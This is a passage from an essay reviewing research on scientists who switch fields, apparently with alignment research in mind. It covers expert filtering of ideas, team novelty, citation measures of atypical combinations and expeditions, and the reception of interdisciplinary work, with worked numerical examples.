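Arts and Fleming explain their two main results separately. Contact with unfamiliar knowledge gives people new things to combine, while lack of expertise makes it harder to produce something valuable. Together these explanations suggest a division of labour in which the newcomer supplies varied ideas and the expert selects among them, since the newcomer can't tell which are promising or which have already been tried.

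In an example with invented numbers, a newcomer has 20 ideas, 2 of them good, and time to test 5. If they choose at random, they will test an average of 5 × 2/20 = 0.5 good ideas.

Suppose an expert screens the list first and passes 80% of the good ideas and 25% of the bad ones. On average, 1.6 good ideas and 4.5 bad ones remain, or 6.1 in all. If the newcomer tests 5 of these, the expected number of good ones is 5 × 1.6/6.1, or about 1.3. That is more than double the number expected without the expert, even though the expert approves nearly three bad ideas for every good one.

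An expert who passes 25% of good and bad ideas alike contributes nothing. About 5 ideas survive, of which 0.5 are good on average, the same as if the newcomer had picked them at random. An expert who passes a smaller share of the good ideas than of the bad ones does harm.

| Who selects | Good ideas passed | Bad ideas passed | Good ideas tested, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, at random | – | – | 0.5 |
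| Expert with good judgement | 80% | 25% | 1.3 |
| Expert who can't tell them apart | 25% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Expert biased against good ideas | 10% | 25% | 0.2 |

An expert is useful if they approve good ideas at a higher rate than bad ones, however strict or generous they are overall.

An expert may also judge some good ideas much better than others. Suppose one of the two good ideas fits the field's accepted views and the other contradicts them, and the expert approves the first 95% of the time and the second 10% of the time. With the expert, the newcomer will test about 0.95 good ideas on average, nearly twice as many as alone, but the chance of testing the unconventional one falls from 25% to about 9%. A study that counted citations would show a clear benefit from the expert, even though the idea that justified bringing in an outsider would usually go untested.

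Some evidence suggests that powerful insiders can hold back good ideas from outsiders across a whole field. When eminent scientists die, according to Works in Progress, their direct collaborators publish less, while other scientists publish more and their work becomes more likely to be highly cited. This may be due more to the eminent scientists' control over journals, grants and jobs than to the advice they gave their partners.

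How much the expert's filter helps also depends on how much time the newcomer has. A newcomer with time to test all 20 ideas would find both good ones without help, whereas the expert with good judgement would let through only 1.6 of them on average. With these numbers, testing only the ideas the expert approves becomes worse than ignoring the expert once there is time for more than 16 tests. The newcomer can avoid this problem by testing the approved ideas first and then the others. This is a reason to prefer an insider who can advise but not veto.

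The illustration leaves out the expert's time, which may be the scarcest resource in a small field. It also assumes that experts only select among ideas. In practice, the expert may improve a bad idea, supply a better one, build the apparatus or write most of the patent. Arts and Fleming's main results would look much the same in any of these cases.

### How far to trust the comparison

The biggest difficulty is that inventors and experts choose each other. An expert who can recognise a good idea will use that ability to choose projects, and this alone could produce a difference in citations.

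Suppose 20 newcomers have one project each, and 2 of the projects are good. Experts join half of the good projects and a tenth of the bad ones, but contribute nothing. On average they join 1 good project and 1.8 bad ones, so about 36% of the joint projects are good, compared with about 6% of the rest. Anyone comparing the two groups would conclude that experts greatly improve projects, but the difference comes entirely from which projects they joined, and fixed effects don't remove this kind of difference.

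This selection can still be useful, because a newcomer who fails to interest any expert may drop the project as a result and save time. If the newcomer goes ahead anyway, the selection improves only the experts' own records.

Studying deaths partly avoids this problem, because inventors choose their collaborators but not when those collaborators die. UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Esposito on inventors whose collaborator died prematurely. Esposito sorted inventions into more than 120 fields and called a field fast-moving if its patents cited relatively recent work. The death reduced the survivors' later patenting more in fast-moving fields than in slow ones. This is better evidence that a collaborator contributes something, and it suggests that the contribution is larger where knowledge goes out of date quickly, as it does in alignment. But the survivors were not necessarily newcomers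 who had been working with an expert in their new field. A death also disrupts work in ways that have little to do with lost knowledge.

Another possible explanation for the citations is the expert's reputation. Other inventors may already follow a well-known specialist's patents and overlook the same invention from a stranger. The expert would then help the newcomer in the way a referee from the target field may have helped the PhD applicants whom Xiang and colleagues studied. But reputation should matter somewhat less for patents than for papers, because applicants have a legal duty to disclose relevant earlier inventions they know of, and patent examiners, who have little reason to favour well-known inventors, add many citations themselves. The apparent benefit of using the literature also suggests that knowledge matters, since citing a chemistry journal does not give a patent a famous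 co-inventor.

Finally, inventions can often be judged sooner than theories. A patent describes something its inventors say can be made or done, and an expert in pumps can often tell fairly quickly whether a proposed pump will leak. In mathematics or the more conceptual parts of alignment research, it may take years to find out whether an idea was good, so experts have less feedback to help them learn to judge ideas.

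*The Pace of Change and Creative Performance* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2018) used the collapse of the Soviet Union, as Agrawal and colleagues had, but compared specialists with generalists among theoretical mathematicians. Generalists performed better where change was slower, and specialists gained the advantage where it sped up, plausibly because they could absorb and use the new results sooner. If so, an insider would be more valuable to a newcomer in a fast-moving theoretical field, although the study compared the two kinds of mathematician and did not pair them.

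### When a games console replaced the specialists

If an expert mainly contributes knowledge, a switcher might get that knowledge elsewhere. Florenta Teodoridis, an economist of innovation, studied what happens when this becomes possible, using the case of a video-game accessory.

Microsoft launched the Kinect, a sensor that follows players' movements, on 4 November 2010. The same day, Adafruit, a maker of electronics kits, offered $1,000 for free software that would let the sensor work with other machines. Microsoft objected and mentioned the police, and Adafruit doubled the prize. A week later, Héctor Martín, a Spanish computer science student, won it. He had bought his Kinect that morning and didn't own the console it was made for.

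Before the Kinect, researchers who needed to track motion in three dimensions used either ordinary cameras with elaborate software or special cameras costing $10,000 to $20,000. Both required someone to write custom programs that cleaned up the images and inferred the missing parts. The Kinect cost $150 and did much of this automatically. Furman and Teodoridis (2020) describe this change in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories* and judge that it let a novice extract usable data without specialist coding.

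In *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (2018), Teodoridis examined how cheaper motion-sensing technology changed research teams. The technology took the place of motion-sensing specialists whom teams would otherwise have wanted. It also drew in specialists from other areas, who entered by collaborating with generalists, researchers with broader knowledge. The most useful partner for these outsiders was now someone who could connect their speciality to the new tool.

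That result limits how far one can generalise from Arts and Fleming. An insider helps a newcomer most when the field's knowledge is hard to get any other way, and a good tool can change that within a week. The Kinect, however, replaced one well-defined skill. A roboticist could use it to locate a hand, but not to judge whether the project was worth doing. It also made tests cheaper, so newcomers could try more ideas themselves, which by the arithmetic above reduces the need for an insider to filter them. Language models may do more of the expert's work than a sensor could. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) found that advanced authors' average pivot size rose from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025, while junior authors' stayed fairly stable, though many other things changed in those years.

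Furman and Teodoridis then followed individual researchers. From computer science and electrical engineering publications in the four years on either side of the launch, they identified 12,549 insiders, who had already published on motion sensing, and 9,590 outsiders, who first did so after the launch. They matched both groups with researchers who had similar earlier output, numbers of co-authors and variety of topics. They also matched the outsiders on closeness to the field, judged by whether a researcher had written with people in the field on other subjects, or with those people's co-authors.

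Insiders published 9% more than their matches after the launch, and outsiders published 65% more. The insiders gained even though the machine had just taken over part of their job. Furman and Teodoridis suggest that the insiders spent the time they saved on other problems. One insider, for example, adapted computer-vision methods to diagnosing malaria.

The 65% figure probably overstates how much the Kinect helped outsiders. The group includes only outsiders who published on motion sensing after the launch, and people who are about to write many papers are more likely to write one on any given subject. These outsiders averaged about 6.7 papers over the four later years, while their matches averaged about 4.1. Some of that gap must come from selecting the group by what its members went on to publish. Furman and Teodoridis still found a gain when they left out the motion-sensing papers, which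 they read as a sign that the technology's benefits spread. But the same gain would appear if the group contained people who were already going to publish more on every subject.

In the same data, the outsiders' number of new co-authors rose from about 2.1 a year to 3.5, while their matches' number stayed at about 2.1. But the outsiders also published more papers. Dividing the average number of new co-authors by the average number of papers gives about 2.1 per paper in both groups after the launch. By this rough measure, entering the field with a Kinect didn't take unusually many new collaborators. The data don't show how many of those collaborators were insiders.

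In *Don't underestimate the role of generalists in innovation*, a commentary for *Fortune*, Teodoridis (2021) argues that companies should mix generalists with specialists. She describes her work with Furman as a finding about teams, although its main estimates compare individual researchers. She also cites *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge* (Nagle and Teodoridis, 2020), which found that researchers who had published on more diverse topics were three times as likely as specialists to take up the Kinect. So the outsiders who used this cheap sensor were disproportionately people used to moving between subjects. A scientist who has spent thirty years on one problem lacks that practice and may need more help than they did.

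Generalists can also help teams of inventors. *The Renaissance Man is not dead!*, a study of patents in the electrical and electronics industry, found that when there was no well-defined path for combining knowledge, teams with generalists did better than comparable teams without them. Alignment research lacks such a path, which favours a broadly trained newcomer. It also changes quickly, and the evidence from mathematicians suggests that this favours the specialist. A pair could in principle have both advantages, but neither study tested this.

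### Newcomers and incumbents on the same team

More recent studies of papers measure how a team's mix of new and experienced people affects its work. Several look at disruption. A paper counts as disruptive when later papers cite it without citing the earlier work it drew on, as if it had made that work unnecessary.

*Beginner's Charm* (2025) examined the share of a team's authors who had never published before. Teams with a larger share of beginners produced more disruptive papers, regardless of team size, and teams with a larger share of senior authors tended to produce less disruptive ones. According to the study's announcement, *New Preprint*, the sample included over 28 million articles from 1971 to 2020, and beginner-heavy teams drew on broader and less canonical sources and combined them in more unusual ways.

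The choice of sources may explain some of the result. If a paper relies on obscure references, later authors who cite it will seldom cite those references too, so it will score as disruptive even if it didn't overturn earlier work. A beginner could therefore get a high score because they hadn't read the standard works.

Beginners also differ from field switchers in research experience. A physics professor who takes up alignment has already published, perhaps hundreds of times, and would count as one of the senior authors. The important question is whether such a person behaves more like a beginner, because the field is new to them, or more like a veteran, because they have done research before.

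The most favorable evidence for switchers may come from research on fresh teams, whose members have not written together before. A switcher's first project with an insider will usually involve such a team. *The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research* (2020) found that fresh teams produced more original work, as measured by disruption, and influenced a wider range of disciplines than established teams. But their papers tended to receive fewer citations over ten years.

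This is the same trade-off as in Arts and Fleming's patents, more novelty but less value, except that here it comes from a new partnership rather than a new field. It seems to conflict with Hill and colleagues' finding that teams with new co-authors tended to have more impact. Both findings may hold, because adding one stranger to an established group is different from assembling a group of strangers. If so, a switcher might do better to join an insider's existing team than to start a new one with that insider, and a funder who judges a partnership by the citations to its first paper may be judging it too soon.

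Experienced team members also differ in how much room they leave for new ideas. According to the announcement of *Beginner's Charm*, disruption was high when beginners worked with other early-career researchers, or with co-authors whose earlier work had been disruptive. This doesn't show that such co-authors caused the disruption, since adventurous beginners may seek them out. But it is a reason to look at an insider's past work, as well as their years in the field, before asking them to judge a newcomer's ideas.

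## Citation studies of unusual combinations of knowledge and of outsiders

People who recruit outsiders often hope that they will combine ideas nobody in the field would have put together. Researchers can use reference lists to check roughly whether such combinations succeed, because a paper that cites both a geology journal and a linguistics journal combines two subjects that most papers don't.

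### Unusual pairs of sources on a conventional base

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, analysed the references of 17.9 million papers from all fields of science. For each year, they counted how often papers cited each pair of journals together. To find out how often this would happen by chance, they had a computer shuffle the citations. Every paper kept its number of references and its number of citations, spread over the same years, but which paper cited which became random. They then gave each pair of journals a z-score:

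z = (actual count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

Suppose papers cite a geology journal and a linguistics journal together 40 times in a year. In the shuffled data this happens 100 times on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The z-score is (40 − 100)/15 = −4, so the pair is atypical. If papers had cited them together 400 times, the score would be 20 and the pair would be conventional. Among real pairs from 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored about 22 with *Experientia* and about −18 with *Life Sciences*.

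A paper that cites seven journals contains 21 journal pairs. Uzzi and colleagues ranked each paper's pairs by score, from lowest to highest, and used two of the scores. The middle score, here the eleventh, measures *median conventionality*, which counts as high if it is in the upper half of all papers. The score a tenth of the way up, here the third lowest, measures *tail novelty*, which counts as high if the score is below zero. If the three lowest scores are −9, −6 and −4 and the middle one is 120, the paper is high on both measures because most of its journal pairs are conventional but a few are unusual.

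Most papers are very conventional. Fewer than 4% had a middle score below zero, and about 41% had high tail novelty. Crossing disciplines isn't enough to make a combination atypical, since many such combinations are common. Only 40% of journal pairs from different disciplines scored below zero in the 1990s.

For papers published between 1990 and 2000, the share that became hits was:

| | Low tail novelty | High tail novelty |
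|---|---|---|
| Low conventionality | 2.05% | 5.33% |
| High conventionality | 5.82% | 9.11% |

Papers high on both became hits nearly twice as often as the average paper but made up only 6.7% of the total. The pattern also held within most fields and in other decades.

Uzzi and colleagues stress the mixture of conventionality and novelty, but in their numbers the two advantages add up, with no extra bonus for having both. High conventionality goes with about 3.8 more hits per hundred papers whether or not a paper has high tail novelty, and high tail novelty goes with about 3.3 more whether or not the paper has high conventionality. So the table is not evidence that a conventional base makes a novel idea more valuable, which is what one might hope happens when a switcher works with an insider.

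The measure of conventionality is also flawed because a z-score grows with the number of citations involved, even if the pair is no more typical. If papers cite two journals together twice as often as expected by chance, the pair's z-score is about 10 when the expected count is 100 and about 100 when it is 10,000. Papers on heavily studied subjects therefore look more conventional than papers on less studied ones, and they also have more people to cite them.

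Teams introduced novelty more often than single authors. High tail novelty appeared in 36% of papers with one author, 40% of those with two, and 50% of those with three or more. Conventionality was about the same whatever the number of authors, so teams added unusual combinations without giving up the conventional base. Uzzi and colleagues suggest that this is how teams cope with the burden of knowledge.

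The finding by Uzzi and colleagues fits the idea of a newcomer who supplies the unusual sources and an insider who supplies the usual ones. But they did not look at what each paper's authors had worked on before. Three virologists who cited a physics paper would count the same as two virologists and a physicist who cited the same papers. Larger teams also had more impact at almost every mix of novelty and conventionality, so the mix can't be the only reason that teams do well.

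### What large pivots lack

Hill and colleagues applied the same two measures to their data on pivots. Among papers with the smallest pivots, 31% had high tail novelty and 79% had high conventionality. Among those with large pivots, 49 to 58% had high tail novelty, but only 27 to 30% had high conventionality. Scientists who make large pivots tend to make combinations that are new to science as a whole, not just to themselves, but their papers usually lack the conventional base.

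This suggests that an insider, who knows which sources the field normally uses together, could supply the missing grounding. Hill and colleagues tested whether the lack of grounding explains the pivot penalty by including pivot size, novelty and conventionality in the same regressions. A substantial penalty remained, and they conclude that it comes mainly from pivoting itself.

A rough calculation from the table above supports the same conclusion. It starts from a hit rate of 2.05% and adds 3.8 points times the share of papers with high conventionality and 3.3 points times the share with high tail novelty. This predicts a hit rate of about 6.1% for the smallest pivots and 4.9% for large ones. The actual rates were 7.4% for the smallest pivots and 2.2% for the largest. The mix of sources accounts for less than a quarter of the actual gap between small and large pivots, because the greater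 novelty of large pivots offsets much of their lower conventionality.

An insider might still help this way. If a partner could raise the share of large-pivot papers with high conventionality from 28% to 79% without reducing their novelty, the same calculation predicts about 1.9 more hits per hundred papers. That would nearly double a hit rate of 2.2%, but most of the penalty would remain. The calculation assumes that drawing on conventional sources causes papers to be cited, though it may only be a sign of something else.

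Conventional references may be a matter of presentation. Uzzi and colleagues note that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although he had developed them with his new calculus, and that Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with the familiar breeding of dogs, cattle and birds. An insider could add the expected references to a draft in an afternoon, which might make the paper easier for readers to accept but wouldn't improve the research.

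However, reference lists leave out much of what an insider knows. If that unwritten knowledge is most of what newcomers lack, an insider could reduce the pivot penalty a good deal without changing the paper's conventionality score. The regressions are therefore evidence against only one explanation of how insiders help.

### Surprise and knowledge expeditions

The later *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) is much more encouraging for outsiders. Shi and Evans built a model that predicts which combinations scientists will publish next, and treated a paper as surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability. They applied it to biomedical papers, physics papers and American patents.

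The model deals separately with a paper's contents, meaning keywords for such things as diseases, chemicals and methods, and its contexts, meaning the journals it cites. It learns from earlier papers how strongly each keyword or journal belongs to each of a number of hidden fields. These strengths are probabilities that add up to 1. The surprise of a combination is:

surprise = −log Σ_d Π_i θ_id

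Here θ_id is the probability that item i belongs to field d. For each field, one multiplies the probabilities of all the items in the combination, then adds these products across fields and takes the negative logarithm of the sum.

In an example with only two fields, chemistry and biology, one chemistry journal has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, another has 0.8 and 0.2, and a biology journal has 0.1 and 0.9. For the two chemistry journals, the sum is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, so the surprise is about 0.3. For the first chemistry journal and the biology journal, the sum is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the surprise is about 1.7.

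Given one real combination from the next year's biomedical papers and one random combination, the model identified the real one 98% of the time for keywords and 99% for journals, so combinations it rated unlikely would plausibly have surprised scientists too.

Shi and Evans defined a hit as a paper among the 10% most cited of its year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising contents were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising contexts were four times as likely. Papers with the most surprising combinations of both were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits. The two kinds of surprise were almost unrelated. A paper on a widely used program for searching DNA and protein databases, for example, was in the 97th percentile for its contexts but only the 15th for its contents, because it drew on distant fields to build a tool and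 didn't report a surprising biological finding.

Papers that won a Nobel Prize had unusually surprising contents but less surprising contexts than the average paper. Shi and Evans suggest that citations can come from scientists in any field, while prizes usually come from within a discipline. An outsider might therefore be widely cited but get little credit from the field they entered.

Shi and Evans then asked where surprising work comes from. They measured three things about a paper's authors:

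| Source of surprise | What it measures | Link with hits in biomedicine | Link with hits in physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One career | How unlikely the combination of journals is in which a scientist has published, averaged over the authors | Hit rate rises gradually | Minor and uncertain |
| A mixed team | How unlikely the combination is when the authors' journals are pooled | Hit rate rises gradually | Minor and uncertain |
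| A knowledge expedition | How far the authors' journals are, on average, from the one in which the paper appears | Hit rate rises faster, to 3.5 times that of a random paper | Strongest of the three |

In a *knowledge expedition*, researchers from one field address a problem and an audience in a distant one. The most surprising expeditions had about a 35% chance of being a hit by this definition, 3.5 times the 10% chance for a random paper. Shi and Evans give no comparable multiple for careers or teams, only curves that rise more slowly. The physics results come from their supplement, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprises Produced by Expeditions of Outsiders*, which also shows no significant link between expeditions, careers or teams and hits among patents.

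An insider on the team lowers a paper's expedition score. In the example with two fields, a chemist whose journals all resemble the first chemistry journal is at a distance of 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 from the biology journal, while a biologist whose journals resemble the biology journal is at a distance of 0.18. If they have published in the same number of journals and write a paper together for the biology journal, their average distance is 0.5. The longest expeditions are therefore mostly by teams with few or no insiders.

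Shi and Evans also found that long expeditions were more likely to be hits even when the authors' careers and teams were unsurprising. An example would be a chemist, or a group of similar chemists, publishing in biology without a biologist. So outsiders who get a paper published in a distant field can be highly cited without an insider as co-author.

This doesn't show that the outsider teams would have done worse with an insider. Shi and Evans did not compare outsiders who had moved equally far from their own fields with and without an insider. Some of the apparent outsider teams may even have paired an outsider with an insider. If a senior chemist has published in thirty journals and a young biologist in two, the biologist hardly changes the team's average. A biologist who advised the team but wasn't an author would not change it at all.

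The scores for careers and teams are also not fully comparable with those for expeditions. The formula for careers and teams multiplies one probability per journal, so the score rises as people publish in more journals. A chemist who had published in three journals like the first one would score 0.3, and after ten such journals would score 1.1 without ever leaving chemistry. The expedition score is an average, so it doesn't rise just because there are more journals.

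General journals may cause a more serious problem. Suppose a journal covers all of science and the model spreads it evenly over twenty fields. Its distance from any specialist is then 0.95, so a biologist who publishes ordinary biology there appears to have made a long expedition. Papers in the most famous general journals also attract many citations for reasons unrelated to outsiders. Shi and Evans report that surprising contents and contexts help to predict hits even when the journal is known, but this check doesn't cover expeditions.

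### Outsiders who enter after a leading scientist dies

The outsiders in Shi and Evans's data had all published, but others may never try to enter a field because someone already dominates it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

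Azoulay and colleagues used an algorithm that compares titles, abstracts and keywords to find the papers most similar to each paper from a star scientist's laboratory in the last five years of the scientist's life. They counted each set of similar papers as a subfield. They then compared 3,076 subfields whose star had died with 31,142 similar ones whose star was still alive.

After a star's death, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while scientists who had never written with the star published 8.6% more. The increase was greatest among the most cited papers. The number in the top 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise.

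Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. These papers addressed the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent ideas and cited work from outside it. This looks much like a knowledge expedition, although usually a short one. Subfields averaged only about 76 papers when their star died, so an outsider might work on a neighbouring problem in the same department.

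These newcomers seem to have entered largely without insiders. When Azoulay and colleagues could identify several of a paper's authors, they classified the paper by the one who had done the most work in the subfield, so a paper counted as an outsider's only if no identified author was an insider. However, they could identify only faculty members at American medical schools and scientists with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They would have missed a postdoctoral researcher or a foreign scientist who knew the subfield well.

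The stars don't seem to have kept people out deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. In line with this, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-average citations, but by only 4% after the death of a less cited one.

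The stars' collaborators may have done more to keep outsiders out. In the subfields of the most eminent stars, work by outsiders grew by about 14% when few or none of the star's collaborators had recently sat on an NIH panel, and did not grow when more of them had. It also grew less in subfields where researchers often coauthored papers with one another. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because such subfields may differ in other ways, and several of the differences could be due to chance.

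This is good evidence that insiders can hold newcomers back, but these newcomers were not the insiders' collaborators. A switcher who works with a leading insider might find it easier to enter the field because the insider's friends would be less likely to object. The study can't test this, since its count of newcomers' work excluded papers with any of the star's former co-authors. It does suggest that a funder should be wary of making one eminent insider responsible for every newcomer, as that person's views could then shape the field even more.

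It is also unclear whether science gained overall. The newcomers didn't publish more in total, so their work in the subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping may help a field in its early years, when researchers need shared assumptions and methods to build on one another's work. If so, gatekeeping might do less harm in alignment than in the established subfields they studied.

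### Teams of explorers and specialists

Even if insiders sometimes keep good ideas out of a field, they may be needed to make use of the ideas it does accept. *Sails and Anchors* (Pelletier and Wirtz, 2023) examined this by looking at what biomedical researchers had published before they joined a team. It used a language-based method that places papers on similar subjects close together. It classed researchers as exploratory if their earlier papers were spread widely, and as exploitative, or specialist, if those papers clustered around one subject. It also measured how far apart the team members were.

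Teams whose members were further apart combined more distant knowledge, with no sign of a limit. Teams with more exploratory members also produced more novel combinations and received more citations, but only up to a point, after which both declined. Teams made up mostly of specialists tended to consolidate existing work. The most disruptive papers and the most distant combinations came from teams with a substantial share of both exploratory members and specialists.

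Pelletier and Wirtz believe that exploratory researchers generate ideas, while specialists question them and fit them into existing theory. Arts and Fleming's patent data suggest a similar division of labour, in which experts filter ideas. But Pelletier and Wirtz compared the make-up of teams with how well their papers did, and didn't observe whether specialists questioned their colleagues' ideas. Scientists with good ideas may also find it easier to attract both kinds of colleague.

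Switchers and insiders can each be either explorers or specialists. A chemist who has spent thirty years on one family of catalysts is a specialist by this measure, even on their first day in a new field. If the chemist joins an equally specialised insider, the team has two specialists in distant subjects and no explorer. An insider who has worked on many subjects might suit this chemist better than the field's leading expert on one of them. A switcher who has already changed fields several times might do best with a specialist.

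### Why outsiders win in one study and lose in another

Hill and colleagues found that papers do worst when their sources are furthest from those their authors used before. This is compatible with Shi and Evans's finding that papers do best when they appear in the journals furthest from those where their authors published before.

Risk alone doesn't explain the difference between these two studies. A common explanation is that bold moves usually fail but occasionally succeed brilliantly, but both studies counted highly cited papers instead of averaging citations, and Hill and colleagues found no recovery for large pivots even among the top 0.1%.

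Rare successes could still be part of the answer if expeditions make up a small share of large pivots. Suppose 1,000 papers have large pivots and 22 of them (2.2%) become hits. If 50 of the papers are long expeditions with 3.5 times the usual 5% chance of a hit, they will produce about 9 of those hits. The other 950 will produce 13, a hit rate of only 1.4%. With these numbers, expeditions can do very well while large pivots as a group do badly, as long as no more than about an eighth of large pivots are expeditions of this kind.

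Surprising papers may also do well because many failed expeditions never get published. A referee of Shi and Evans's paper, then titled *Science and Technology Advance through Surprises*, objected that many surprising combinations are "crackpot ideas" that peer review removes. The few that survive have passed an unusually hard test, so they can be expected to do well. Shi and Evans accept this limitation and expect that the success of surprising papers depends on the scepticism they had to overcome.

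For example, suppose scientists attempt 100 long expeditions and 100 ordinary projects. If 20 of the expeditions are published and 35% of those become hits, there will be 7 hits. If 80 of the ordinary projects are published and 10% of those become hits, there will be 8. Published expeditions would be 3.5 times as likely as published ordinary projects to become hits, but scientists starting an expedition would have a slightly lower chance of a hit. At these hit rates, the advantage disappears if expeditions are less than about 29% as likely as ordinary projects to be published.

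The filter is probably not very severe at the end of a project, since most of the large-pivot preprints that Hill and colleagues followed were eventually published. But a scientist who gives up after a year in an unfamiliar field usually has no preprint. To count such failures, researchers need a setting that records every attempt, such as a problem-solving contest. Hill and colleagues' main results also come from published papers, so selection can explain the conflict only if it is stronger for expeditions than for other large pivots. It may well be stronger, since the authors on an expedition have to persuade editors and referees who don't know them.

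The two studies also used different comparison groups. Hill and colleagues compared papers from the same field and year, while Shi and Evans compared all biomedical papers from the same year. An outsider who moves into a subject where everyone receives many citations will therefore gain in Shi and Evans's comparison but not in Hill and colleagues'. Hill and colleagues also compared scientists with themselves, whereas the expedition result comes from comparing different scientists, some of whom may be bold, well connected and highly cited wherever they publish.

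But the biggest difference is probably in how the two studies measure distance. Pivot size depends on what an author cites, and expedition distance depends on where an author publishes. A physicist who has studied how rumours spread through networks might use the same mathematics to study measles. If the physicist cites mostly the same physics journals but publishes in an epidemiology journal, the pivot is small and the expedition is long. If the physicist instead reads the epidemiology literature and cites it throughout, but publishes in a physics journal, the pivot is large and there is hardly any expedition. Using journals as the unit doesn't explain the pivot penalty, since Hill and colleagues still found it when they sorted references into 154 broad fields.

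The outsiders who succeed may therefore be those who apply what they already know to a new problem, rather than starting again as beginners. The newcomers who entered subfields after a star's death did this when they worked on the subfield's central questions with sources from elsewhere. An insider would help such outsiders most by helping them choose a question that matters to the field and explain the answer to its readers. An insider who insisted that the physicist first learn to work like an epidemiologist might cause a large pivot away from the physicist's existing knowledge, rather than a long expedition that uses it.

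## How interdisciplinary work fares in citations, grants and careers

A scientist who applies existing knowledge to a new field's questions still has to persuade the people who decide what that field publishes and funds. Studies of *interdisciplinary research*, which draws on more than one discipline through one person's knowledge or a mixed team, show how those people respond. Many scientists in these studies never changed fields, but some of the studies include rejected proposals, rejected manuscripts and careers that ended early, which most evidence on pivots leaves out.

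### Weaker work or biased judgement

Interdisciplinary work may do badly because it is weaker. Its authors may know each subject less well than a specialist would, or spend so long explaining terms to each other that they have little time left for research. It may also do badly because reviewers mark down good work they can't fully follow, or that comes from people they don't regard as colleagues.

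If a switcher's work is weaker, they need an insider who will catch mistakes and supply missing knowledge, but if the judges are biased against it, an insider could help just by rewriting the introduction and adding a familiar name to the paper.

A low success rate doesn't show which explanation is right. One test is to compare the weakest work that was accepted. Suppose a panel funds ordinary projects that it expects to earn at least 20 citations but requires 30 from interdisciplinary ones. If its forecasts are good, the weakest interdisciplinary projects it funds will earn more citations than the weakest ordinary ones. If the standards were equal, the weakest funded projects of both kinds would do about equally well. Researchers usually compare averages instead, which can mislead because a few very successful projects raise a group's average even when the standard is the same for everyone.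 A better test is to have different judges assess the same work.

### Late citations from other fields

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied how long novel papers take to gain recognition. Novelty and interdisciplinarity overlap a good deal. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, cite a correlation of 0.89 between Uzzi and colleagues' measure of novelty and a standard measure of interdisciplinarity.

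Wang and colleagues studied 1,056,936 articles published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs that were harder to combine. In the long run, highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the 1% most cited and to inspire other highly cited work. Within the first five years, however, novel papers were less likely than others to be top cited, and VoxEU reports that their advantage became statistically significant only after at least nine years.

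The extra citations came from other fields. In their home field, novel papers were not cited significantly more than the rest. They also tended to appear in journals with a lower impact factor (the average number of citations per article) than expected.

Weak work alone can't easily explain this pattern, since weak papers seldom become among the most cited a decade later. Readers and editors probably undervalued some of these papers at first, though not necessarily the typical novel paper. Citations varied more for novel papers than for others, so an editor could have been right to doubt most of them and still have missed the rare success.

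An insider might get a novel paper noticed sooner in its home field, but Wang and colleagues didn't study who the authors were.

### Nearby fields and distant ones

Studies disagree about whether combining similar or distant fields is better. *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?* (Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D'Este, 2015) distinguished three features of the references in papers from four scientific fields. Variety is the number of disciplines cited, balance is how evenly the references are spread among them, and disparity is how different the disciplines are. For example, a chemistry paper that takes a tenth of its references from physics, biology and materials science has high variety but low balance. If it took half from chemistry and half from anthropology, it would have low variety but high balance and disparity.

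Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found that citations rose with variety and fell with balance and disparity, though for all three, a moderate amount went with more citations than a very small or very large amount. They offer two possible reasons for the poor results of distant combinations, which their data can't separate: such projects may fail more often, or readers may be reluctant to cite papers that mix very different bodies of knowledge.

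Larivière, Haustein and Börner (2015), in *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact*, found nearly the opposite. Most interdisciplinary combinations were associated with more citations, and the gain grew with the distance between the subjects. However, they analysed pairs of subjects that papers cite together rather than whole papers. A mostly conventional paper with a single distant pair would count in favour of distance, so their result may also suggest that a few unusual sources help.

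Wang, Thijs and Glänzel (2015), in *Interdisciplinarity and Impact*, counted citations over thirteen years and found that they rose with disparity (how different the fields are), though by less and less. Like Yegros-Yegros and colleagues, they found that citations fell with balance (how evenly a paper draws on its fields). This suggests that partners from different fields may be cited more if their paper clearly belongs to one field and borrows from the other than if it gives each field half.

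### More citations but fewer papers

Citations per paper don't capture the papers that nobody found time to write. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, studied both citations and output, using about 32,000 articles by 854 scientists at 52 American research centres that work with industry. They scored each article by the subjects of the works it cited:

interdisciplinarity = 1 − Σ s_ij p_i p_j

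Here p_i is the share of references in subject i, and s_ij is the similarity of subjects i and j, based on how often papers cite them together. The sum covers every combination of subjects, including each subject with itself, where the similarity is 1. A paper whose references are split equally between two subjects scores 0.10 if their similarity is 0.8 and 0.45 if it is 0.1.

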